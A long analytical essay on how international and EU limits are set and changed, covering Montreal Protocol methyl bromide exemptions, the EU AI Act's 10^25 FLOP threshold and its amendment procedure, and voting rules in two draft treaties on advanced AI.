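Article 6 of the treaty requires the parties to review the limits at least every four years, based on reports by expert panels. Of the three panels, the Scientific Assessment Panel covers the atmosphere, the Environmental Effects Assessment Panel covers the harm that ultraviolet light does, and the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) studies whether users can do without a chemical and at what cost. In November 2003, for example, the parties told all three to update their 2002 reports by the end of 2006, for a decision in 2007, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–14 November 2003* (2003). TEAP also reports every year on narrower questions.

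The panels advise and the parties decide, as in Codex. Under its terms of reference, TEAP should work by consensus and reflect minority views in its reports. TEAP's committee on methyl bromide faced a harder problem in 2003, when it had to decide what to write when it doubted a government's claim but couldn't disprove it.

### A fumigant that farmers did not want to give up

Methyl bromide is a toxic gas that kills insects, weeds, rodents, fungi and worms. Farmers inject it into the soil before planting strawberries or tomatoes, and millers fumigate buildings with it. After listing it in 1992, the parties first froze its use in developed countries at the 1991 level. An adjustment in 1995 set a phase-out for 2010, and another in 1997 moved the date to 2005, according to EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (2004), the American rule on exemptions. Developing countries had until 2015.

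The 2005 deadline had an exception for uses that the parties agreed were "critical". Under their 1997 criteria, a use qualifies only if the government requesting the exemption determines that farmers or firms would otherwise suffer "a significant market disruption", and if they have no technically and economically feasible alternative. The technical committee reviews the claim about alternatives but not the claim about market disruption. Countries may produce new methyl bromide for these uses only if their stocks are insufficient, and they must show that they are working on alternatives.

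By the Nairobi meeting in November 2003, twelve countries had submitted 95 requests totalling 14,903 tonnes, including 352 tonnes for golf course turf. The United States alone requested nearly 10,000 tonnes.

The governments disagreed about whether alternatives were feasible in the circumstances of a particular request. They largely agreed that alternatives existed, and later declared together that feasible ones existed for most uses, but not always in those circumstances. Californian strawberry growers already used alternatives on more than 30% of their land, but said that local regulations, soil types and steep slopes ruled them out elsewhere. Some alternatives worked but lacked a permit under national law, which the government making the request could perhaps change.

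Nobody had defined "economically feasible" either. Suppose a grower makes a profit of $10,000 per hectare with methyl bromide and $8,500 with the best alternative. An agronomist can measure the 15% loss, but somebody has to decide whether it makes the alternative infeasible. The committee asked the parties for guidance but did not get a definition.

For 47 requests, covering 10,514 tonnes, the committee could not work out why an alternative would fail, but accepted the government's statement that it would. It put these requests into a new category called "noted", which gave governments no answer on about 70% of the tonnage. In Nairobi, governments told TEAP to sort the requests again into "recommended", "not recommended" and "unable to assess". By March 2004 the committee had recommended 44 of the 47 wholly or in part, for 8,511 tonnes. When it could not check a claim, it gave the applicant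 the "benefit of the doubt", so some recommendations rested on what governments had told it rather than on its own assessment.

### Nairobi, November 2003

The European Community wanted yearly exemptions, which would shrink over time and never exceed 30% of a country's baseline. The United States wanted exemptions for several years at once and argued that the 30% cap had no legal basis. Canada agreed that the cap went beyond the treaty, while Japan said that 30% was too high. A working group met almost non-stop from Monday to Friday but failed to reach agreement. The parties postponed four questions about methyl bromide to an extraordinary meeting in March, the first in the treaty's history.

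The 30% figure had a basis in the treaty, which had already cut developed countries to 30% of their baseline in 2003. Anything higher would have raised their use in the year when it was supposed to end. CBS News reported that the Americans were asking to increase production by nearly 30%, which fits a rise from 30% to about 39% of baseline. The British government said afterwards that excessive exemptions should not phase methyl bromide "back in" (Hansard, 2004).

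In principle, the opponents of large exemptions could have waited. The treaty banned production from 1 January 2005 except for uses that the parties had agreed were critical, so without an agreement there would have been no exemptions. That should have put pressure on the United States to accept European terms.

The pressure was weaker than it looked, for two reasons. First, the United States warned that it might override the treaty if the parties refused it exemptions, according to India Environment Portal's *The US and the EU clash again* (2003). Rumours also circulated before the March meeting that it would withdraw, though it denied them. Second, the Europeans wanted exemptions too, and seven Community members, led by Italy and Spain, eventually received about 4,000 tonnes between them, a third of the permitted production.

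### Montreal, March 2004

The compromise was a "double cap", with one limit on use and another on new production. Eleven countries could use a total of 13,256 tonnes in 2005, well over four-fifths of what they and others had requested, but no country could produce or import more than 30% of its baseline for exempted uses. Any use above that had to come from stockpiles. The exemptions ran for one year, as Europe wanted, and the parties postponed the American proposal for longer ones.

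The Earth Negotiations Bulletin puts the highest national exemption at 34% of baseline, which must be the American one. Since 7,659 tonnes was 30% of the US baseline, the full baseline was about 25,500 tonnes, and the other amounts follow approximately:

| United States | Tonnes | Share of baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Limit before the phase-out (2003–2004) | 7,659 | 30% |
| Request for 2005 | Nearly 10,000 | About 39% |
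| Use permitted in March 2004 | About 8,700 | 34% |
| New production or imports permitted | 7,659 | 30% |

The ceiling on American production therefore did not fall when the phase-out date passed. In August 2005 the EPA moved to release another 611 tonnes from stocks (EPA 2005). An environmental group told the Montreal meeting that the United States already held stockpiles equal to more than 40% of its baseline. If so, the stockpiles exceeded the whole exemption, and it is hard to see how new production met the treaty's test on stocks. But decision-makers lacked reliable figures, and participants in the talks said precise accounting of stockpiles would be needed to keep the cap from becoming a loophole.

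The meeting also showed how easily a technical body can get drawn into the bargaining. The Californian strawberry growers asked for 1,542 tonnes, more than the committee had recommended. Its co-chair, Jonathan Banks, at first agreed from the floor. The European Community objected that the committee should not change its figures on request, and Banks then said he had only repeated the number, not endorsed it. On the other side, the United States and eight other countries warned TEAP not to apply any standard that the parties had not approved. Governments agreed to review the committee's membership, conflict-of-interest rules and working methods. They also required it to publish its reasons when it rejected a request.

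The double majority rule probably affected one result, even though nobody voted. The European Community had proposed an adjustment under which developing countries would cut methyl bromide in steps between 2005 and 2015. Many of these countries refused to discuss it before they knew how much the rich countries would keep using, because their farmers sold the same crops in the same markets. The Community could not have outvoted them, because an adjustment needed a majority of the developing countries, so the parties agreed to return to the matter "preferably by 2006". Under the 1987 rule, developed countries with enough votes could have imposed the cuts on states that used little methyl bromide.

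### From 13,256 tonnes to three

The exemptions did not become permanent, although many delegates had feared in 2004 that they would. UNEP's *Decision XXXV/15* allowed 3.857 tonnes of methyl bromide for 2024, all of it for strawberry runners (young plants for sale to growers) in Canada. UNEP's *Decision XXXVI/8* allowed 2.85 tonnes for the same use in 2025, which is 99.98% less than the exemptions agreed in March 2004. In June 2025 Health Canada cancelled the use of methyl bromide on soil before planting, according to *Do you use Methyl bromide and its associated end-use products?* (2025), so Canada has probably made its last request of this kind. These figures exclude fumigation for quarantine and before shipment, which has a separate exemption.

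Yearly exemptions probably helped alternatives spread. Each applicant had to come back with data on alternatives and, from 2006, a national plan for ending its critical uses. TEAP had warned that multi-year approvals would discourage the development of alternatives. But alternatives might have spread anyway as regulators approved them, and no country tried longer exemptions, so their effects can't be compared.

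### Was ozone an easy case?

People often propose the Montreal Protocol as a model for other treaties. The main objection is that it had unusual advantages: companies could make substitutes for CFCs, only a few firms produced the chemicals, and a fund paid for the extra costs of poorer countries. By early 2004 this Multilateral Fund had paid out more than $1.3 billion. On this view, governments accepted a binding majority rule because they expected to lose little by it, and they would not accept such a rule for something more valuable.

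The usual reply is that they agreed on the rule before most of these advantages existed. The dates support this only in part:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 1987 | Governments adopt adjustments by two-thirds vote, weighted by consumption |
| March 1988 | A panel led by NASA confirms that the ozone layer is thinning, and DuPont, the largest CFC producer, announces that it will stop making CFCs |
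| June 1990 | The London meeting creates the fund and adopts the double majority |
| November 1992 | The parties list methyl bromide |
| November 2003 | They still disagree about where its alternatives work |

The reply is right about the original rule. In 1987 companies knew of possible substitutes for CFCs but did not yet sell them on a large scale, and there was no fund. A UNEP document from before the signing shows that negotiators had put weighted voting into a draft while they were still choosing between eight and ten years for the 50% cut. However, the small number of producers was an advantage from the start.

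It is wrong about the present rule. Developing countries got the double majority and the fund at the same meeting, so the dates are no evidence that they would have accepted binding adjustments without the fund. The fund is still part of the bargain, and IISD reports that the parties will negotiate its 2027–2029 budget in November 2026.

Methyl bromide is a better test than CFCs, because the voting rule was already in place when the parties listed it and its users were thousands of farmers instead of a few chemical firms. Gareau (2010) argues that the United States lacked economic incentives to give it up, and that industry dominates outside representation in ozone politics, especially when the science is uncertain. Despite this, the parties used an adjustment to bring the phase-out forward by five years. However, they could not get it fully in place on time in the country that used the most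 methyl bromide, and getting close to zero took about two decades of yearly exemptions.

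## The EU's computing threshold for AI models: a number that changes unless blocked

The European Commission can change the AI Act's computing threshold on its own, and the change takes effect unless the European Parliament or a large majority of EU governments objects in time. Under the Montreal Protocol, a new limit can bind a state that voted against it, but enough other parties must first vote for it.

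The EU's AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ (a one followed by 25 zeros) for the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a general-purpose AI model. These models can do many different tasks, and include those behind chatbots. Above the threshold, the law presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses a systemic risk. The model is still allowed, but the company must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure (Erben, Negele and colleagues, *Training Compute Thresholds*, 2025). These duties have applied since August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission can also investigate companies, order corrections and impose fines (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026).

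### Counting the operations

A language model consists mostly of parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts. It learns from text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token, the computer first runs the model forwards to make a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter. It then works backwards to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about four. The usual estimate of training compute is therefore

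6 × parameters × training tokens.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion = 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

This is nearly four times the threshold. A more detailed calculation, which includes the extra computing that long passages of text require, gives 4.06 × 10²⁵, a difference of about 6%.

Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only those active parameters count. Two invented models, trained on the same amount of text as Llama, show how much this matters:

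| Model | Active parameters | Training compute | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| Invented, 70 billion parameters, all active | 70 billion | 6.6 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Invented, 600 billion parameters, few active | 40 billion | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | No |

A company can also estimate training compute from its hardware. Suppose it runs 16,000 chips for 70 days, each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training uses 40% of that capacity. The total is about 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Erben and colleagues prefer this method because it reveals fewer trade secrets, but they want companies to report both estimates so that regulators can compare them.

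The two estimates usually agree within a factor of two, and Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than ten as a sign of under-reporting. A company that used 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP could give a hardware estimate of 0.8 × 10²⁵, a fifth of the true figure, and stay well within this wide margin. Regulators would need other evidence to catch it, such as a model that performs suspiciously well for its reported compute, or a tip from an employee.

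### Where 10²⁵ came from

Parliament and the Council agreed on the law in December 2023 but published no calculation behind the 10²⁵ threshold. Erben and colleagues say only that it was "likely" meant to catch models as capable as the most advanced ones of the time. The Commission said then that it covered OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. A bigger argument in the talks was whether to have binding rules for such models at all. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy had proposed relying on codes of conduct. The final law has binding rules, but they are fairly light for most general-purpose models and heavier for those that pose a systemic risk.

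A few weeks before the deal, an American executive order set a threshold ten times higher, requiring companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The United States has since revoked the order (*Beyond Training*, 2026).

*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) calls both numbers arbitrary and says they lack scientific grounding. No experiment shows harm beginning at 10²⁵, and the threshold has no equivalent of a no-effect dose in rats. This objection is less serious than it would be for a residue limit. The threshold is only used to select models for closer attention, so it should be judged by whether it selects the right ones.

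### Up or down?

Training compute has some practical advantages as the basis for a threshold. A company can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test. Outsiders such as cloud providers may be able to check it without seeing how the model works. It is also expensive, so the duties fall mainly on companies that can afford them. In the past, models trained with more compute have fairly consistently performed better.

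This relationship has weakened, however. Better algorithms let a company reach the same capability with less compute. Companies can also improve a finished model by letting it compute for longer before it answers. If a company trains a model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and then lets it spend a hundred times as much computation on each question, the model may solve much harder problems, but its training compute is still below the threshold. *Beyond Training* concludes that the threshold remains useful as a first screen during training but can't govern what happens afterwards.

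Critics who call the threshold outdated may want it raised or lowered, depending on which models they want to monitor. It should rise as companies train larger models if the aim is to monitor only the most advanced ones, but fall as algorithms improve if the aim is to monitor every model above a fixed level of capability.

Training compute for notable models grew four- to five-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, according to Erben and colleagues. Assume that this continued from the end of 2023 to the middle of 2026, and that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given capability each year (an invented rate). The two aims then give these numbers:

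| Aim | What happens to 10²⁵ in two and a half years |
|---|---|
| Keep pace with the largest models | Rises to between 3 and 6 × 10²⁶ |
| Keep catching models as capable as those of 2023 | Falls to about 2 × 10²⁴ |

They differ by a factor of more than a hundred. No measurement can settle which aim is right, and the law doesn't clearly settle it either. It defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which suggests a rising number. But the clause on updates, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 51*, lists "algorithmic improvements" as a reason to amend the threshold, which would normally justify lowering it.

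Erben and colleagues favour the first aim and recommend raising the threshold to 10²⁶ and reviewing it twice a year. They fear that a lower threshold would cover many old models that probably pose no systemic risk. They would rather use other means to deal with capable models trained with relatively little compute.

The study also considers a formula, such as setting the threshold at a tenth of the largest known training run. This resembles the tuna countries' solution, but companies, unlike tuna, could manipulate the result. A company could announce an enormous training run to lift the threshold above its other models, or keep a run secret to hold the threshold down for its rivals. The formula would also ignore improvements in algorithms. Partly for these reasons, the study leans towards a permanent expert body that reviews the number continuously.

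### How many models exceed it

In April 2025 about 30 publicly available models exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP and two exceeded 10²⁶, according to estimates cited in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025). Some of the 30 may fall outside the law, because it is unclear whether models that only make images or video count as general-purpose. Erben and colleagues say compute thresholds work best when they cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced models. By these estimates, neither 10²⁵ nor the 10²⁶ they recommend would have done that in April 2025, though the number of models above 10²⁶ was bound to grow.

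Later figures are much less certain because few companies publish their training compute. Erben and colleagues forecast between 25 and 2,007 models above 10²⁵ for dates from August 2025 to August 2026, a range too wide to be much use for planning a regulator's work. Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold in the coming months.

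The EU's code of practice is a voluntary guide to complying with the law. The experts who drafted its safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties, according to a document on artificialintelligenceact.eu. One company can have several models, so that assumption is compatible with 30 models but hardly with several hundred.

Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Commission's evaluation unit has 36 staff. That is slightly more than one person per model if there are 30 models, but with 300, each person would have to cover about eight. The Commission could still concentrate on the few most capable models without changing the threshold. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that regulators should focus on the companies that develop those models. But companies with less capable models would keep their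 duties unless the threshold were raised or they received individual exemptions.

### Who has to object

The law tells the Commission to amend the threshold by "delegated acts" when this is necessary to reflect the state of the art. A delegated act is a measure by which the Commission changes or supplements details of a law, using a power that the law itself grants. The EU treaties allow this only for "non-essential" elements, which is a modest description of a number that decides which models get the heaviest duties. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XI* gives the procedure:

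1. The Commission consults experts named by each member state. They advise but do not vote.
2. It adopts the act and sends it to Parliament and the Council at the same time.
3. Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either of them can extend this by another three.
4. If neither objects, the new number takes effect. If both say early that they will not object, it can take effect sooner.

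Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union sets the majorities needed to object to any delegated act, so the AI Act does not state them. Parliament needs a majority of all its members, 361 of 720, so an absence or abstention has the same effect as a vote against the objection. The Council needs the stricter kind of qualified majority, 20 of 27 states with at least 65% of the EU's population, because an objection is not a vote on a Commission proposal. The Commission gave the same figures in 2022, when it used a delegated act to classify some gas and nuclear projects as green investments.

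This is a harder test than in the committee that voted on glyphosate, where 15 states with 65% of the population can reject a draft. Suppose that the Commission raises the threshold to 10²⁶, that Parliament does not object, and that every government not counted as an opponent supports the change:

| Governments opposed | Delegated act | Committee vote, as for glyphosate | New law (the Council's part) |
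|---|---|---|---|
| 5, with 20% of the population | Takes effect | Approved | Approved |
| 10, with 40% | Takes effect | No opinion, so the Commission may decide after an appeal | Fails |
| 19, with 70% | Takes effect | Rejected | Fails |
| 20, with 70% | Blocked | Rejected | Fails |

In the third row, the number takes effect even though 19 governments with 70% of the population oppose it. Abstaining also helps the act pass, whereas it would count against the act if states had to approve it. Germany, France, the Netherlands and Belgium together have about 40% of the population, so if they abstained, the other 23 governments could not block the act. But if the Commission lowered the threshold to 10²⁴, Germany and France would need at least 18 other governments to help them block the change.

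Either Parliament or the Council can also revoke the power at any time, though acts already in force stay valid, according to Hannes Snellman's *Chapter XI*. activeMind.legal's *Article 97* states that the power lasts five years from 1 August 2024 and then renews automatically unless one of them opposes this. Revocation requires the same large majorities as an objection, so a government that failed to block a new threshold would be unlikely to get the power revoked.

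### Exceptions in both directions

The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise on the risks of general-purpose models. The criteria include the number of users, scalability and access to tools, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024).

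*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues for using this power on ESM3, a model that generates proteins. Its developers trained it with about 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the threshold. The argument relies partly on the type of data the model takes in and produces. A biological model might be dangerous because of its subject matter, even if training it took much less computation than training a chatbot, and a single compute threshold for all subjects cannot reflect that.

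A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, and can try to rebut the presumption by arguing that its model "exceptionally does not present systemic risks", as Pinsent Masons explain. This is hard to show before the model has been trained, although the company can compare its plans with earlier models.

What the company has to prove depends on how one reads the law. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that high capability is necessary but not sufficient for systemic risk. On that reading, a company could concede that its model is among the most capable and still contest the risk. But in its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission expects the company to base its case on the model's capabilities, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's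 Legal Edge, 2025).

National governments give their views mostly through the AI Board. Agence Europe's *AI Board holds first orientation meeting* describes it as a body of senior representatives of the Commission and the member states that oversees the next steps in applying the law. The Board advises but cannot veto the threshold. According to the European Commission's minutes, officials presented their planned guidelines on general-purpose models in early 2025, and members asked questions and commented.

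The AI Act also has a committee in which states vote by the same procedure as for glyphosate. The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.97-98* explains that this procedure applies to implementing acts, which are measures for carrying out the law. A change to the threshold is a delegated act, so the committee does not vote on it.

### Requests for a higher number

The threshold has not changed since 2023. In January 2025, France asked the Commission to update it before the duties began that August (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025, *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*). The French economy ministry was trying to promote AI start-ups such as Mistral AI. By July, Germany was also pushing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*). The Canadian AI researcher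 Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief the AI Board on 18 September about its intentions.

In October 2025 the Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre (2025), published a collection of studies by outside experts. In one, Erben and colleagues advised raising the threshold to 10²⁶. Another proposed measuring a model's "reach", or how many people use it, as a further sign of systemic risk (CADE, *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*). The studies do not represent the Commission's position.

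The Commission proposed amendments to the AI Act that November but left the threshold alone. CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, complained to Euronews (2025) that the Commission had missed a chance to raise an "outdated compute threshold". But the Commission says it can change the threshold without an amending law (European Commission, 2025). In April 2026, Bertuzzi wrote that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although experts and governments had urged one.

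Parliament and the Council could have changed the threshold in their amending law, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), with a majority in favour in both. The law took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk uses of AI, but not those for general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. In August, *Article 51* still set the threshold at 10²⁵. By early October, the Commission had announced no delegated act to change it.

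The public disagreement has been mainly between some governments, which want a higher threshold, and the Commission, which has not acted. No government seems to have argued publicly for keeping or lowering it. France and Germany cannot use their right to object because the Commission has adopted nothing to object to. The procedure makes it easy for the Commission to change the threshold, but it gives governments no way to make the Commission start the process.

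A lawsuit would also be difficult. A company won in court after the Commission left its application for a GM crop undecided. But the AI Act requires a new threshold only "when necessary" and sets no deadline, so a court would probably give the Commission considerable discretion over when to set one.

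## Draft treaties on advanced AI: who could change the limit

No international body sets binding limits on advanced AI. The EU's computing threshold triggers duties for models on the European market but bans none of them, and the United States and China, which lead the field, have no vote on it. Campaigners and researchers who want a worldwide limit have therefore written draft treaties. Two of these contain detailed voting rules, which would lead to quite different results when states dispute the evidence.

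### What governments have agreed so far

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House calling the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after President Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese State Council calling them the "AI Dialogue". In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

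Trump and President Xi Jinping then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, according to Bessent, they agreed no major military operation should start without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the two governments did not put this in any written statement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither has explained how anyone would monitor it. The Chinese account promised more cooperation on AI. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. The two presidents expected to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

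None of this limits what companies may train. Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, VOA reports.

The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel warned that policymakers need evidence to govern AI, but that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act. In its first thematic report, on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), the panel urges governments to introduce safeguards before scientists have explained how accidents happen, according to TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI, il panel ONU chiede regole subito ai governi*.

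The panel assesses risks, but there is no risk manager like the Codex Commission to turn its reports into a limit. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked for one at a summit in Barbados on 23 November. He wants governments to set up a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, by next year, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*.

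### Fifteen votes or two vetoes

One draft treaty accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They argue that artificial superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at every mental task), if built with anything like present methods, would lead to human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains the other draft, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group. Soares gave them feedback. The two drafts set the same compute limits and share much of their wording, and they differ mainly in who decides.

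Article III of the book's treaty creates an agency with a 15-member council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) have reserved seats, and the other ten members are elected for two years. Each member has one vote, and none has a veto. If the council has not reached consensus after 24 hours, a majority of the members "present and voting" decides.

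The council in the Scher draft starts with two members, the United States and China. Its decisions require consensus, and each member can also veto decisions by the agency's technical staff. The two governments can add members or invite other countries to join debates without voting rights.

| | Book's treaty | Scher draft |
|---|---|---|
| Council | 15 members | United States and China at first |
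| Confirm a new compute limit | Majority of those voting | Both must agree |
| Exempt a safe use, such as medical AI | Two-thirds | Technical staff, unless either vetoes |
| Inspect a suspected secret site | Majority | Both must agree |
| Appoint the director-general | Two-thirds | Both must agree |

Scher and colleagues defend the small council by arguing that an agreement is more flexible when fewer parties have to approve a change. That is true when the parties want roughly the same thing, but the southern bluefin tuna commission went years without agreeing on a catch limit when it had only three members.

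The consensus rule also lets China or the United States block a special inspection on its own territory. Scher and colleagues try to compensate with permanent inspectors at declared data centres, protection for whistleblowers, and a ban on states interfering with each other's satellites and other means of surveillance. But special inspections are meant for suspected undeclared sites, where the veto would do the most harm.

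Under Article IV of the book's treaty, exempting a particular use takes two-thirds of the council, which is ten votes if it means all 15 members. Raising the limit for everybody takes only a majority, provided the agency's staff propose it. Eight governments that want a large medical model could therefore fail to get a narrow exemption but succeed in raising the general limit.

The voting rules themselves would be very hard to correct later. *Article XIV* treats a change to them as an amendment, which fails if a single party votes against it. Even when the council recommends an amendment, any party can stop it by objecting within 90 days.

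### Why the ban starts at 10²⁴

Both drafts sort training runs by compute:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval, and inspectors may monitor it |
| Below 10²² FLOP | Free |
| Further training of a finished model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The drafts would set the ban at a tenth of the EU's compute threshold. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B used about forty times as much compute as they would allow.

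Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training it. They chose 10²⁴ because it is slightly below the compute used to train models near the state of the art in August 2025, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 (3 × 10²⁴). They expect models below that level to be safe with the algorithms of the time, and they want a margin in case algorithms improve.

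How long the margin lasts depends on how fast they improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third every year. To keep banning models of the same capability, the limit would have to fall from 10²⁴ to

- 3.3 × 10²³ after one year,
- 1.1 × 10²³ after two years,
- 3.7 × 10²² after three years.

After about four years, the compute limit would fall to the level at which monitoring now starts. A compute limit alone would need constant cuts, so Scher and colleagues also want to ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train. This is probably the most controversial part of their draft, and they concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

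The lower number is based on hardware. Sixteen H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, cost about $500,000 in 2025, and the Scher draft requires anyone with more computing capacity than that to keep it in a monitored facility. The draft calculates that 16 of these chips would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, so a hobbyist is unlikely to cross the monitoring threshold by accident. They would need two years to reach 10²⁴, which would slow anyone trying to cheat without a larger cluster.

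The separate limit on further training covers models that already exist. By mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴, and the public can download many of them. No treaty can recall copies already downloaded, but Scher and colleagues think one could still prevent large improvements to them.

They describe all these numbers as best guesses.

### Thirty days after a disputed evaluation

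Both drafts let the director-general change the compute limits at once if inaction "poses a security risk". The change lasts thirty days and then needs the council's approval.

Suppose a company has trained a model with 6 × 10²³ FLOP, which the treaty allows with approval. One team of testers reports that the model can break into a well-defended computer network without help. A second team thinks the model had seen the solution during training, so the test shows very little. The director-general lowers the threshold for the ban from 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²³ FLOP without waiting for the teams to agree. Training runs between the two thresholds are now illegal for thirty days.

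Under the book's treaty, the council can keep the lower limit by a majority vote. Two-thirds of its members, or ten, must take part for the vote to be valid. If "present and voting" leaves out abstentions, as it normally does, these are some possible results:

| Members present | For the lower limit | Against | Abstaining | Limit from day 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 8 | 7 | 0 | 3 × 10²³ |
| 10 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 3 × 10²³ |
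| 10 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 3 × 10²³ |
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10²⁴ |
| 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 10²⁴ (too few present) |

Six votes are enough if only ten members come and all of them vote, and four can be enough if others abstain. The United States and China could both vote against the lower limit and still have to live with it. (*Article XIV* refers to "a majority vote from the Executive Council", which could be read as eight of all 15 members. A real treaty would have to say which it means.)

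The last row shows a weakness in the quorum. If seven members vote against the lower limit, they lose 8 to 7. If they stay away, only eight members are present, the council can't vote, and the lower limit lapses on schedule. Six absences are enough to block the vote, so the five permanent members could do it with one other member. If an emergency limit needs confirmation, the vote should have either no quorum or one that opponents can't block by staying away.

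The Scher draft has a simpler voting rule. The lower limit survives only if both the United States and China approve it. The draft is less clear about when either country can end it. One clause keeps the lower limit in force for thirty days, but another gives each council member a veto over the technical body's decisions and sets no waiting period.

Under both drafts, the looser limit returns if the council does not confirm a stricter one. The EU chose the opposite default for radioactive food in 1987, keeping emergency limits in force if ministers deadlocked. The drafts' default is surprising from drafters who fear extinction, but governments may be more willing to let one official tighten the limit if the change expires automatically. A mistaken ban would then delay companies by only a month.

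A lapse could still matter quickly. Take a run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP on 16,000 chips, each of which can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and works at 40% of its capacity:

5 × 10²³ ÷ (16,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = about 78,000 seconds, or 22 hours.

A company could start such a run when the lower limit lapsed and finish it the next day, long before the council had another chance to agree.

### The inspectors' signatures

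Whether the company may start depends on who approves individual runs, because anything above 10²² still needs permission.

In the Scher draft, inspectors from the United States and China must both approve each training run in writing at the facility, so either can block it. This largely reverses the result of the example. Suppose China wants to keep the lower limit and the United States vetoes it. The ban returns to 10²⁴, but Chinese inspectors can still refuse every run above 3 × 10²³. American inspectors could do the same in the opposite case. Although the veto over the limit favours the government that wants a looser limit, the veto over each run means that the stricter government would usually get its way in practice, unless the other offered something in return, such as approval of the stricter government's own runs.

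Under the book's treaty, the agency decides whether to approve a run, and the run counts as approved if the agency does not respond within thirty days. The agency can repeatedly give notice that it needs longer, but a government can appeal to the director-general or the council if the delay is excessive. A director-general who lost a vote on the limit could therefore still delay runs that the limit would have banned.

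Pauses offer an even more direct way round the council. Both drafts let the agency pause "a training run or class of training runs" when monitoring reveals worrying capabilities. The pause lasts until the agency considers the runs safe, with no thirty-day expiry. A director-general could therefore describe all runs above 3 × 10²³ as one class and pause them. The United States or China could veto this under the Scher draft, but the pause clause in the book's treaty mentions no council vote. Governments that want control over emergency limits therefore need control over pauses as well.

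A lower limit also creates work for the inspectors. With a ban at 3 × 10²³, the 16 chips that anyone may own unmonitored could reach the banned level in about seven months instead of two years. To restore the two years, the director-general would have to cut the allowance to about five chips. Both drafts permit such emergency changes. But Scher and colleagues already expect clusters of under 100 chips to be quite difficult to find, so a council could easily adopt an unenforceable limit.

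### Why large states would want a veto

Researchers have proposed "hardware-enabled guarantees", chips that enforce agreed rules on their owners. Some who work on this idea argue that major states will insist on a veto wherever other countries could use their votes against them. Losing such a vote could change what a state's own data centres are able to do, which is more serious than having to accept a rule it dislikes.

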